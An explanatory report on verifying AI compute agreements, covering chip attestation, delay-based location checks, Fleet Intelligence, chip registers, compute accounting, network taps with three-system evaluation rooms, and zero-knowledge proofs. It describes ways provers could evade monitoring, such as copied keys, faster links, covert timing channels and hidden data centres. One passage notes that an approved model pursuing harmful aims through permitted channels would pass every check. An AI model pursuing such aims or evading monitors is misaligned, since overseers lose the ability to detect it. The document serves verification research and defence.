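Regulators whose software supports both sets of algorithms must still decide which keys to trust. A regulator outside China who can check an SM2 signature has to decide whether to accept the Chinese authority that certified the key, and a Chinese regulator has to make the same decision about NVIDIA's certificates.

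### Checking a cluster of NVIDIA and Ascend chips

Suppose the company expands its service to 16 servers, eight with eight NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs each and eight with eight Ascend 950 chips each. The regulator wants evidence from all 128 accelerators and from every server's main processors.

The company first declares each accelerator's public key, which server holds that accelerator, and how the servers are connected. The regulator then sends each server a different random number. If everything works, the regulator receives 128 accelerator reports and 16 processor reports. To check them, it needs the following from each side.

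| Item | NVIDIA servers | Ascend servers |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificates | NVIDIA's for the GPUs, and Intel's or AMD's for the main processors | Huawei's for the accelerators, and the processor maker's, which may also be Huawei |
| Signed reports | GPU and switch reports, plus a processor report that covers the driver | Equivalent reports that contain the regulator's random number, with a full description of their format |
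| Reference values | Hashes from NVIDIA's public store and the processor maker | Signed hashes of the Ascend firmware, the driver and the CANN software |
| Withdrawn certificates | NVIDIA's online service, or a recent copy of its answers | An equivalent list from Huawei |
| Algorithms | Software that checks the signatures of NVIDIA and the processor maker | A statement of which algorithms Huawei uses, and software for SM2 and SM3 if necessary |

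The company also has to supply the source code of its serving program, the hash of the original model file, and the hash of any version converted for the Ascend chips.

Suppose that 127 accelerators pass and one GPU reports firmware that doesn't match any published value. Someone may have tampered with the GPU, but it may also be running a test version from NVIDIA, or the regulator's list may be out of date. A sensible rule would be to take the GPU out of service until the company explains the mismatch, and to treat a second unexplained mismatch more seriously. The regulator has to set such rules in advance, because chipmakers' reference values don't include them.

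The connection between the two halves needs separate evidence. If the company processes prompts on the NVIDIA chips and generates answers on the Ascend chips, the key-value cache has to pass between them. NVIDIA's link encryption covers only NVIDIA's own hardware, so the servers would have to encrypt this traffic themselves, with keys that appear in both servers' signed reports. Otherwise the company could insert an unreported machine between them.

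RFC 9334 describes a similar arrangement for a router made of several parts, in which one part collects the evidence from the others and sends it on. In the mixed cluster, one maker's hardware would then be collecting and sending the evidence from its competitor's. The regulator can avoid this by collecting and combining both sets of evidence itself.

### Permission and government pressure

Even if all 144 reports pass, they only identify the software. NVIDIA's reference values list the software NVIDIA has released, whether or not the regulator allows it, and the same genuine driver can be used to serve an approved model or train a forbidden one. To rule out forbidden training, the regulator has to know what the programs above the driver do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts finding this out as another open problem, because a prover can write code that disguises its purpose.

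Governments can also pressure the chipmaker, whose signature supports the whole check. In February 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software that would remove protections from an attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether Apple could be forced to comply. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A government with such powers could try to make a chipmaker certify a false key or sign altered firmware. It could also tell the chipmaker to withdraw the certificates of a foreign customer's chips, so that machines nobody had tampered with would fail the check.

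How much inspectors can learn from a chip depends on who is checking whom. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre could learn a good deal from its NVIDIA chips if the operator was willing to run NVIDIA's firmware. They could learn little from its Ascend chips, because the Chinese government may be able to direct both Huawei and the operator. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have the same problem with NVIDIA chips. Rival states would therefore need designs that do not depend on trusting either side's chips.

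The regulator in the company's country can rely more on attestation, because the company can't order Huawei or NVIDIA to sign anything and neither maker has an obvious reason to risk its reputation for one cloud customer. Attestation could therefore provide strong evidence against a company that swaps its software, even where it would be weak evidence against the chipmaker's government.

The company has the chips in its possession, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that secure hardware must also withstand physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states. The company could also leave machines out of its declaration, such as another rack of accelerators in the next room or in another country. The 144 reports cover only the hardware that responded.

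## Locating chips and counting their computing power

To find undeclared machines, the regulator needs to know how many chips the company has obtained and where each one is. Signal delay can show roughly where a chip is, but only if the chip responds. Factory and sales records can show how many chips should respond. The regulator also needs a common unit to add up the computing power of chips that run at different speeds.

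### Distance from delay

In a location check, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a random number to the chip, which signs it and sends it back. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to cover the distance twice, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100*t* km away. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km and can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,500 km away. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

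The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a congested network.

Even when nobody cheats, replies also take longer than the straight-line distance suggests. Suppose a chip is 100 km from the landmark. A direct round trip would take 1 millisecond, but if the cable follows a 160 km route, the trip takes 1.6 milliseconds. Routers might add 0.4 milliseconds, and the chip might need another 3 milliseconds to compute its signature. The total of 5 milliseconds gives a limit of 500 km, five times the true distance. Most of that error comes from the signature. In a better design, the chip and the landmark agree on a shared secret beforehand, and the chip does only a quick calculation during the timed exchange.

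The figure of 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time assumes that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Microwave links carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond one way, so a smuggler with enough money to build one could make a chip seem closer than it is. To allow for this, a verifier could use 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time, and the 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km.

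The check also needs a secret key that nobody can copy out of the chip. A smuggler gains nothing by putting a computer near the landmark and having it forward the question to a chip in another country, because forwarding takes time. But with a copy of the key, the nearby computer could answer by itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the risk of a copied key the main security issue for location checks.

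Satellite positioning is much more precise than the delay method, but a chip would have to rely on a receiver that its owner controls, and the radio signals are easy to imitate. The IAPS think-tank paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* favors the delay method because it is harder to fake, and concludes that chipmakers could add it cheaply through software alone.

### Accuracy, cost and value

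In September 2026, CSET compared ways of locating chips by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It preferred delay checks to other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail chips to an inspector. Physical inspections also did well, but their cost rises with the number of chips. CSET therefore recommends running delay checks on all chips and sending inspectors to investigate suspicious results.

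*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that CSET expects an accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Reaching that accuracy would allow only about a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay. It is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, where some data centres are less than 32 km from Singapore.

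CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". It expects the checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, in a warehouse or broken. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to find out which, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls its resources "extremely constrained".

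A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running regional services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. American law has treated these two cases differently since the November rule on rented computing, but a location check would give the same result for both.

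### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks for exported AI chips. A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be a delay check or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that a smuggler can move chips before a scheduled inspection, and notes that nuclear inspections are random or come at very short notice.

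Congress seems likely to pass the act. Negotiators included it in the text of the annual defence bill that they released on 8 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote.

The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the interview and reports Foster as saying that they put nothing in writing but reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond to the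 magazine's request for confirmation.

Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but NVIDIA's own product makes it plausible. The association's objection is also weaker if the final text still allows audits, because a chipmaker could then comply without new technology. The difficulty would be the cost of auditing enough sites.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use a program called Fleet Intelligence. The program had been largely voluntary, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported earlier in November that cloud providers in that region had to register to become official partners. NVIDIA says the program covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is probably no more than a few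 per cent of those it has sold. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, more than four times the number the program covers.

The operator installs a small program, or agent, on each server. NVIDIA says the agent reads the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload and errors and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service. Once a day, or on demand, the service also checks signed measurements from each GPU and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA estimates location by measuring the delay between the GPU and its own servers. According to PC Guide, this is about as accurate as looking up an internet address, which usually identifies the right country but often the wrong city.

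Signed measurements work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so an H100 or H200 can't prove its identity through this service. For these older chips, NVIDIA relies on a software agent running on the operator's server. The agent's source code is public, and a dishonest operator could alter it. If the agent rather than the chip answers the timing signal, the delay shows only where the server running the agent is.

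NVIDIA has not announced when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Buyers may accept it anyway. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia who would gladly promise to use the program if that helped them get chips.

### China's suspicion of backdoors

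China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, and to provide documents about the risk. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to read from a machine or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking in exported chips. It also said that, according to American experts, NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and switching them off remotely was mature. NVIDIA has denied that its products contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, as Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* notes.

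Answering a timing signal doesn't give anyone control over a chip. But a Chinese buyer can't inspect all of NVIDIA's firmware, and a future American law could require that firmware to refuse work outside approved countries. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that mature methods can restrict where a chip is used. Fleet Intelligence also collects much more than a location check needs. A record of how heavily each GPU in a country is used would interest a foreign intelligence service, and NVIDIA is subject to American law.

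### Making location checks reciprocal

Fleet Intelligence was built around American priorities. It covers only NVIDIA's products, its results are meant for audits by an American agency, and American licences determine which locations are acceptable. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that an independent operator certified by BIS run the landmarks. This would reduce the chipmaker's influence, but a Chinese data centre would still answer to the US government.

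Two governments could use the same method on each other if Huawei's and NVIDIA's chips both responded to the same kind of signal. Each side would declare its data centres and register its chips' public keys, and the system would check chips against those declarations instead of one country's export licences. Both sides would receive every result. To limit what the chips reveal, they would send only a signature and no data about their workloads.

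The landmarks would be harder to arrange. To locate a chip to within a few dozen kilometres, the verifier needs a landmark about that close, which usually means putting one on the other side's territory. The host could then secretly move the landmark next to a group of hidden chips to make them appear to be at the declared site, so inspectors would have to guard the landmarks or regularly measure the delays between them. A government could avoid some of these problems by agreeing to reveal only which region a chip is in, but the other side could not then tell a declared data centre from a secret one nearby.

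For the company with the Huawei service, the regulator and the data centre are in the same country, so the regulator can install its own landmarks. It would still need Huawei to provide chips that can sign the replies.

### Registers and factory records

Location checks work best with a register that lists every chip's serial number, public key, owner and declared site. Without one, a verifier may not notice that a chip has never responded to a check. Scher and Thiergart suggest building the register from owners' declarations and inspections, or from monitoring of the factories. Cameras at the data centres or signals from the chips would then show whether any chips had moved. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be more reliable than searching for hidden data centres, because only a few factories make AI chips, while a developer can spread training over many sites.

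Semiconductor Engineering describes chip company employees who watched a production run at the factory and accompanied the sealed crates to the buyer, which is expensive and hard to do for millions of chips. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices track the crate or server only until someone finds and removes them.

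A verifier can check the register by comparing it with what the factories produced. Suppose inspectors at a packaging plant count 1,020,000 accelerators in a year and watch the plant destroy 20,000 that failed their tests. If the register lists 985,000, then 15,000 are missing. That is only 1.5% of the working chips, but if they are H200s, their combined computing power is about 20 times the level at which the American rule on rented chips starts to apply. The count must therefore be very accurate, including for broken chips, which an owner could report as scrapped and then repair.

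Factory inspection can't account for chips that already exist. A verifier would have to start with owners' declarations of those chips, and owners of smuggled chips have a reason not to declare them. Inspectors would also need access to both TSMC's factories and the ones that make Huawei's chips. Otherwise, the register would be much more accurate for one side's new chips than for the other's.

### Converting chips into a common unit

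The basic unit of AI computing is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. Chipmakers advertise how many operations a chip can perform per second, but the figure depends on the number format. NVIDIA's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones. NVIDIA also advertises figures twice as high, which apply only if half the weights are zero and the zeros follow a certain pattern.

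Total processing performance, the measure in American export rules, corrects for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so the H100 gets the same score in either format. If a chip's score differs between formats, the highest counts. A rule that BIS issued in January 2026 allows case-by-case licences for China only for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, listed in the rule as an example, scores about 20,900.

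The table applies several measures to the H200 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT, using the makers' published specifications.

| Measure | NVIDIA H200 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | H200 divided by 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second in the fastest format | 1,979 trillion (8-bit) | 2,000 trillion (4-bit) | 0.99 |
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 8,000 | 1.98 |
| H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.98 |
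| H100-equivalents by memory speed | 1.43 | 1.19 | 1.20 |

The Ascend 950DT is slightly ahead of the H200 if each chip uses its fastest number format, but the H200 scores almost twice as high once the measure accounts for each format's bit length. A chip's value in H100-equivalents also depends on which speed is compared. The 950DT counts as about half an H100 by arithmetic speed, which matters most in training, but as more than one by memory speed, which matters most when a chip generates text for a few users.

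If an agreement let each country own the equivalent of a million H100s, China could have about 1.98 million of these Ascend chips under the first definition but only about 840,000 under the second. Negotiators could set separate limits for arithmetic and memory, as the January rule does, but each side would still prefer limits that suited its own chips.

Weighting by bits can also distort comparisons between newer chips. It works well when halving the number of bits doubles the speed, as on the H100 and the Ascend 950DT. But on NVIDIA's B300 the speed triples, from about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second to about 15,000 trillion 4-bit ones. Its 4-bit speed gives the B300 a score of about 60,000, which is 7.5 times the 950DT's, although it is only about five times as fast on 8-bit numbers. The official measure therefore overstates NVIDIA's lead for a developer that trains in 8-bit formats.

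### Thresholds for training

A chip's speed is the number of operations it could perform in a given time, but rules about AI models usually concern the total number used in training. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 for its reporting requirements, and a California law of 2025 uses the same threshold.

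Training most language models takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to change the weights. A model that uses 500 billion weights for every token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the California threshold.

A verifier who can't observe the operations directly can work out how many the chips had time to perform. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator records what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of this as possible, and the unconfirmed chip-hours have to be too few for a forbidden training run. For example, a cluster of 10,000 H200s can do at most 1.5 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers in 90 days. If the verifier has confirmed 85% of the chips' time, they could have done 2.3 × 10^25 operations in the rest, more than twice the European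 threshold. The verifier would have to confirm about 93.5% to rule out a run of that size. In practice, training often achieves less than half of a chip's maximum speed, but a verifier who relied on this would miss an unusually efficient cheater.

Several such clusters could together have enough unexplained time for a forbidden run, even if none had enough alone. Scher and Thiergart therefore warn that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The thresholds also count 4-bit and 16-bit operations equally, whereas the export measure gives a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one.

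A more basic problem is that the number of operations is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart say the size of a training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and list progress in algorithms among the main difficulties for verification. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with a third of the operations, a model that once needed 2 × 10^26 would need only about 7 × 10^25, and a rule that applied only above 10^26 would miss it. Outsiders who have to estimate how much computing a developer used could also wrongly accuse it if their estimate is too high.

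Developers can also improve a model without training it from scratch. A Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to further train a DeepSeek model. Even if each chip ran at its full speed of about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, together they could do only about 2 × 10^24 operations in a month, a fifth of the European threshold. A rule therefore has to specify whether to include the original developer's operations. Distillation causes a similar problem, because the smaller model benefits from computing that went into the larger one. Training thresholds also exclude the operations a model uses when it answers, although many models do better on hard problems if they can compute for longer.

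Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor smaller clusters. At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H200s would need more than five years to perform 10^26 operations, about six months for 10^25, and less than three weeks for 10^24.

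## Verification between states that distrust each other's chips

Suppose the United States and China agree that their data centres will run only models that both have approved. Each would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. Neither could rely on attestation or location checks for the other country's chips, because the chipmaker may have to obey that country's government. Each government would also refuse to let the other read its companies' model weights or their customers' conversations.

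### Hidden functions in chips

Opening up the chips would not rule out hidden functions. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a hidden function may need only a few of them. Researchers have built one without adding or moving any circuits, by changing the dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes this change as nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

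A thorough examination destroys an advanced chip, as Harack and colleagues point out, so inspectors have to assume that the chips in use are the same as the one they examined. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the defences available from design to manufacture and found that none is sufficient by itself. Even an honest chipmaker, which can demonstrate what its chip does, cannot demonstrate that the chip does nothing else.

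### Yes-or-no devices for nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. A warhead's radiation can show whether the warhead is genuine, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets of its design. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, devices that take the measurement, analyse it internally and display only a yes or a no. Cankaya describes two. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware built only to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

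The host worries that a verification device will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that it will accept a fake as genuine, so the device has to be simple enough for both to check. According to Cankaya, the only mutually trusted electronics to come out of three decades of work are extremely minimal chips. One review of the field found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

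An inspector of AI computation can't use a device that simple, because checking an answer can mean rerunning a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Cankaya's design keeps the yes-or-no result but doesn't require a processor that both sides trust.

### One request through the low-trust design

The design, a working draft, builds on the network taps that Cankaya and others proposed for the cables between a cluster and the outside world. A tapped group can be as small as a few hundred accelerators. Guards and sensors watch for any untapped connection. Suppose a customer in Shanghai asks a model in a Chinese data centre a question, and the United States is the verifier.

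1. The question reaches the chips over a tapped cable, and the answer goes back the same way, mixed with all the other traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic, a group of packets at a time, and sends only the hashes to the American side.
3. A splitter gives China an identical copy of what the tap sends. China computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
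4. China stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which questions, answers and file transfers.
5. Later, the American side picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to an evaluation room inside the Chinese data centre.
6. China has to supply the data behind those hashes, along with the chip model, weights, software versions and batch sizes needed to repeat the computation.
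7. Three separate computer systems in the room receive the same data. China trusts one of them, the United States another, and a third party the last. Each system checks the data against the hashes, reruns the model, and checks whether the agreement allowed that model and that use.
8. The systems compare their results. If all three match, both governments receive a minimal report, which may be just a list of the hashes that passed.

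The customer's conversation never leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form. If China can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, either China's records are false or something has malfunctioned. If the three systems disagree, no result leaves the room. The last two cases require an investigation, and the draft lets the governments set the rules for it.

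China has to keep its records for as long as the agreement requires, so evaluators can recheck old records with better software, and a cheater would have to predict what future tests will detect. But the design guards against governments and companies, not against the model itself. One reader of the draft pointed out that an approved model pursuing harmful aims through permitted channels would leave records that match every hash.

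### Why glass is easier to inspect than silicon

The simplest kind of splitter is two optical fibres with their glass cores fused together, so that light entering one divides between both. A splitter has no software, memory or logic in which to hide instructions. Inspectors from either side can examine it under a microscope, or swap it for a spare and take the original to a laboratory. China therefore knows that its copy of the hashes matches the American one, even if it distrusts every chip in the tap.

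The tap could still hide a message in the light, for example in tiny variations in timing. To remove these variations, the signal passes through a Chinese device that converts it from light to electricity and back, and sends it on at a fixed or random time. But this device also gives China a chance to alter the hashes. To detect this, another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the American tap, which compares it with the original. Each side can then check the other's device without trusting its electronics.

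Ordinary network traffic also contains some random numbers, which could carry messages out of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues replace them with numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a random string of bits before either reveals its string, so neither can change its string after seeing the other's. The two sides then combine their strings into a shared one, which has a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The shared string is random as long as at least one side chose its string at random.

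Taps are meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, but they can't stop the work itself. The verifier could also fill the chips' memory with random data, then ask for random pieces of it by a deadline. A prover that had kept some of the memory for other work would have to fetch the missing data from elsewhere and might answer late. Cankaya estimates that filling the fast memory of a whole group of accelerators takes tens of minutes, and that filling the group's solid-state drives takes hours. So far nobody has shown that such a test can tell one server's main memory from another's over a network.

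### Three systems that have to agree

Differences between chips complicate most verification methods, but they are useful here because a flaw that China hides in its own chips is unlikely to exist in American chips and a third country's as well. If an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each system, and the chances are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of corrupting all three.

The chances are independent only if the systems have little in common. Three systems that share a program, or whose processors all come from TSMC, could have the same weakness, and few countries can make fast AI chips. Cankaya's design therefore divides each system into a small, simple processor that one party trusts and an ordinary accelerator that does the heavy computation and that nobody has to trust. The trusted processor controls the accelerator and compares the outputs. The accelerator receives the inputs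 but not the output that China claimed, so it can't just copy that output.

The three systems must also reach the same result despite their differences. Comparing only their verdicts avoids many disputes, but a verdict may depend on whether a rerun matched exactly, and chips of different makes round differently. Using the data centre's type of accelerator in all three systems would avoid this problem, but the systems could then share a hidden function with the chips they are checking. Using different accelerators removes that risk but requires software that imitates the original chip's rounding, which researchers have demonstrated only for NVIDIA chips.

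A system can also block a report by deliberately giving a wrong result. Each such fault can reveal one bit to the verifier, so the two governments would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Even a few leaked bits could matter, because the American system handles Chinese weights and customer data. But the room may need only three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a data centre.

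### Building guarantees into new chips

Taps detect a violation only after it has happened. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, could also prevent one. It puts a second processor, the guarantee processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip. This processor can report what the AI chip has done and restrict what it does next. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask how rival states could come to trust such a device, since the guarantee processor is itself a chip.

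The quickest of the three approaches that Aarne and Petrie describe is to adapt existing security chips, but companies design these in a hurry and to resist less dangerous opponents than states. Open-source designs such as Caliptra are easier to review, although a subtle weakness can go unnoticed even in a public design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards.

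States could also design a new device together and make each other justify every choice. This would make it harder to secretly add a weakness, but it would require close cooperation between rivals.

If the blocs can't cooperate that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor to a common specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the overhead, for example from 5% to 10%, would not make the scheme unworkable. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, which might mean putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

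A bloc could also build the enclosures for its rival's chips, because it would want them to be hard for the rival to open. The same exchange wouldn't work for guarantee processors, since a hidden flaw could let the bloc that built them restrict the other's chips. China's regulator raised a similar fear about NVIDIA's H20.

FlexHEGs would also take longer to deploy than taps. Harack and colleagues expect chips with new built-in mechanisms to take several years to become a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power, and think NVIDIA and Huawei might have to take part. Even the protected modes of existing AI chips need more research before governments could use them to verify workloads, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Harack and colleagues think separate devices, such as taps, might take as little as several months of focused effort. These devices don't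 need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could make them together in an older factory. Rival states could therefore start with taps and add FlexHEGs to later generations of chips.

### Proofs instead of a shared room

With a zero-knowledge proof, the two sides would not need an evaluation room. Let *C* be a public calculation, *x* its public input, *y* its result and *w* some private data. The prover shows that it knows a *w* for which

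*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

without revealing anything about *w* beyond what *x* and *y* already imply. For a language model, *w* includes the weights and all the intermediate values. *C* can also include the hash of the weights, which ties the answer to the approved model. China would produce the proof on its own computers and the United States would check it on its own, so no American machine would handle Chinese data.

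Producing such proofs takes a lot of computation. Cankaya cites ZKML, which needed about an hour on 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory for a model with only 81 million weights. A later system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a Llama model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. At two operations per weight for each token, the ordinary computation takes about 5.3 × 10^13 operations. An A100 could do that in about 0.2 seconds at full speed, so the proof takes several thousand times as long.

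The amount of computation is more manageable if the verifier asks for proofs of only a random sample of requests. At 803 seconds each, one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day and sets aside 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of the fleet, to produce about 11,000 proofs. If every proof passes, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. But 0.028% of 17 billion is almost 5 million requests a day. This sample would rule out large-scale cheating, but not a few thousand uses of an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

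Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 GPUs for a model 100 times as large. This assumes that the computation needed for a proof grows with the square root of the model's size, as it did in zkLLM's tests on much smaller models.

Rounding is the other obstacle, because these proofs work with whole numbers and AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers. zkLLM therefore proves the result of a slightly different version of the model. This hardly affects quality. For the 13-billion-weight model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.520 to 6.528. But even a small change can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, so the proven answer may not match the one the tap recorded. An exact match would require the proof to reproduce every rounding step on the original chip, which nobody has done and which would take more computation.

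Standard zero-knowledge proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which developers often keep secret. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture of image-recognition networks, but a treaty would need a way to hide that of large language models. Cankaya therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement for the evaluation room rather than the first choice.

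### What the RAND and Oxford studies consider feasible

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by researchers at RAND and other organisations, examines six largely independent ways to verify agreements, called layers. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips used for several months.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Gives the most detailed view of a chip's work | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
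| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Can be added to existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted clusters for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Almost ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
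| National intelligence | May not need the other side's consent | Hard for third parties to check |

The study found a plausible solution to every technical problem it identified, but it warns that states could probably get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress. The last three layers could provide some assurance with little preparation.

If the six layers were independent and each missed half of all violations, together they would miss 1 in 64. The real miss rate would be higher because whistleblowing, interviews and some intelligence work depend on the same people, and a small, loyal team could defeat all three.

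In their Oxford study, Harack and colleagues are more specific about timing. They estimate five years for verifying rules on data-centre computation, based on several assumptions they call pessimistic: developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing a model needs, and a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. They are more doubtful about AI-enabled weapons, for which they expect only limited verification even after five years.

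The Oxford team would run the checks in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, instead of a room at each of the prover's sites. A single neutral site is easier to protect than dozens of rooms, but the prover would have to send sensitive data there, at least in encrypted form. Cankaya prefers to keep the data at the prover's site, which leaves more places to guard.

The forecasts range from months to years partly because they cover different things. The forecast of several months is for the separate devices, and the forecast of five years is for a working system of rules on data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives one to two years for preparing the monitoring technology for *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint American and Chinese slowdown of AI development. All these forecasts assume that governments want such a system. They also come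 from a small field whose members often work together (Miles Brundage, for example, is an author of both the RAND and the Oxford studies), so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### Undeclared sites

A tap can't monitor a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. When a reader raised this problem, Cankaya agreed that it was very important but left it out of the design as mainly political. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden chips is the first part of an agreement to fail as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

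Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for just 15% of the chips, but it searched only for large sites. *Plan A*, however, estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mainly from their size and power use and from suppliers' records.

Even then, about 300,000 chips would be missing. If they were as fast as H100s and ran together at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about five days. But they would need about 300 megawatts, and a single site using that much power would be very hard to hide from satellites. To stay below 10 megawatts per site, the owner would have to spread the chips over at least 30 sites, and the slow links between them would make training much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if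 an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

### Cost and performance

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification equipment only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The team behind the taps estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers, and that the parts would be cheap by comparison.

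The prover also has to store everything the taps hash. In the team's worst case, 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around every token. That comes to roughly 7 petabytes a day, but the team considers the cost of storage negligible next to that of the data centre.

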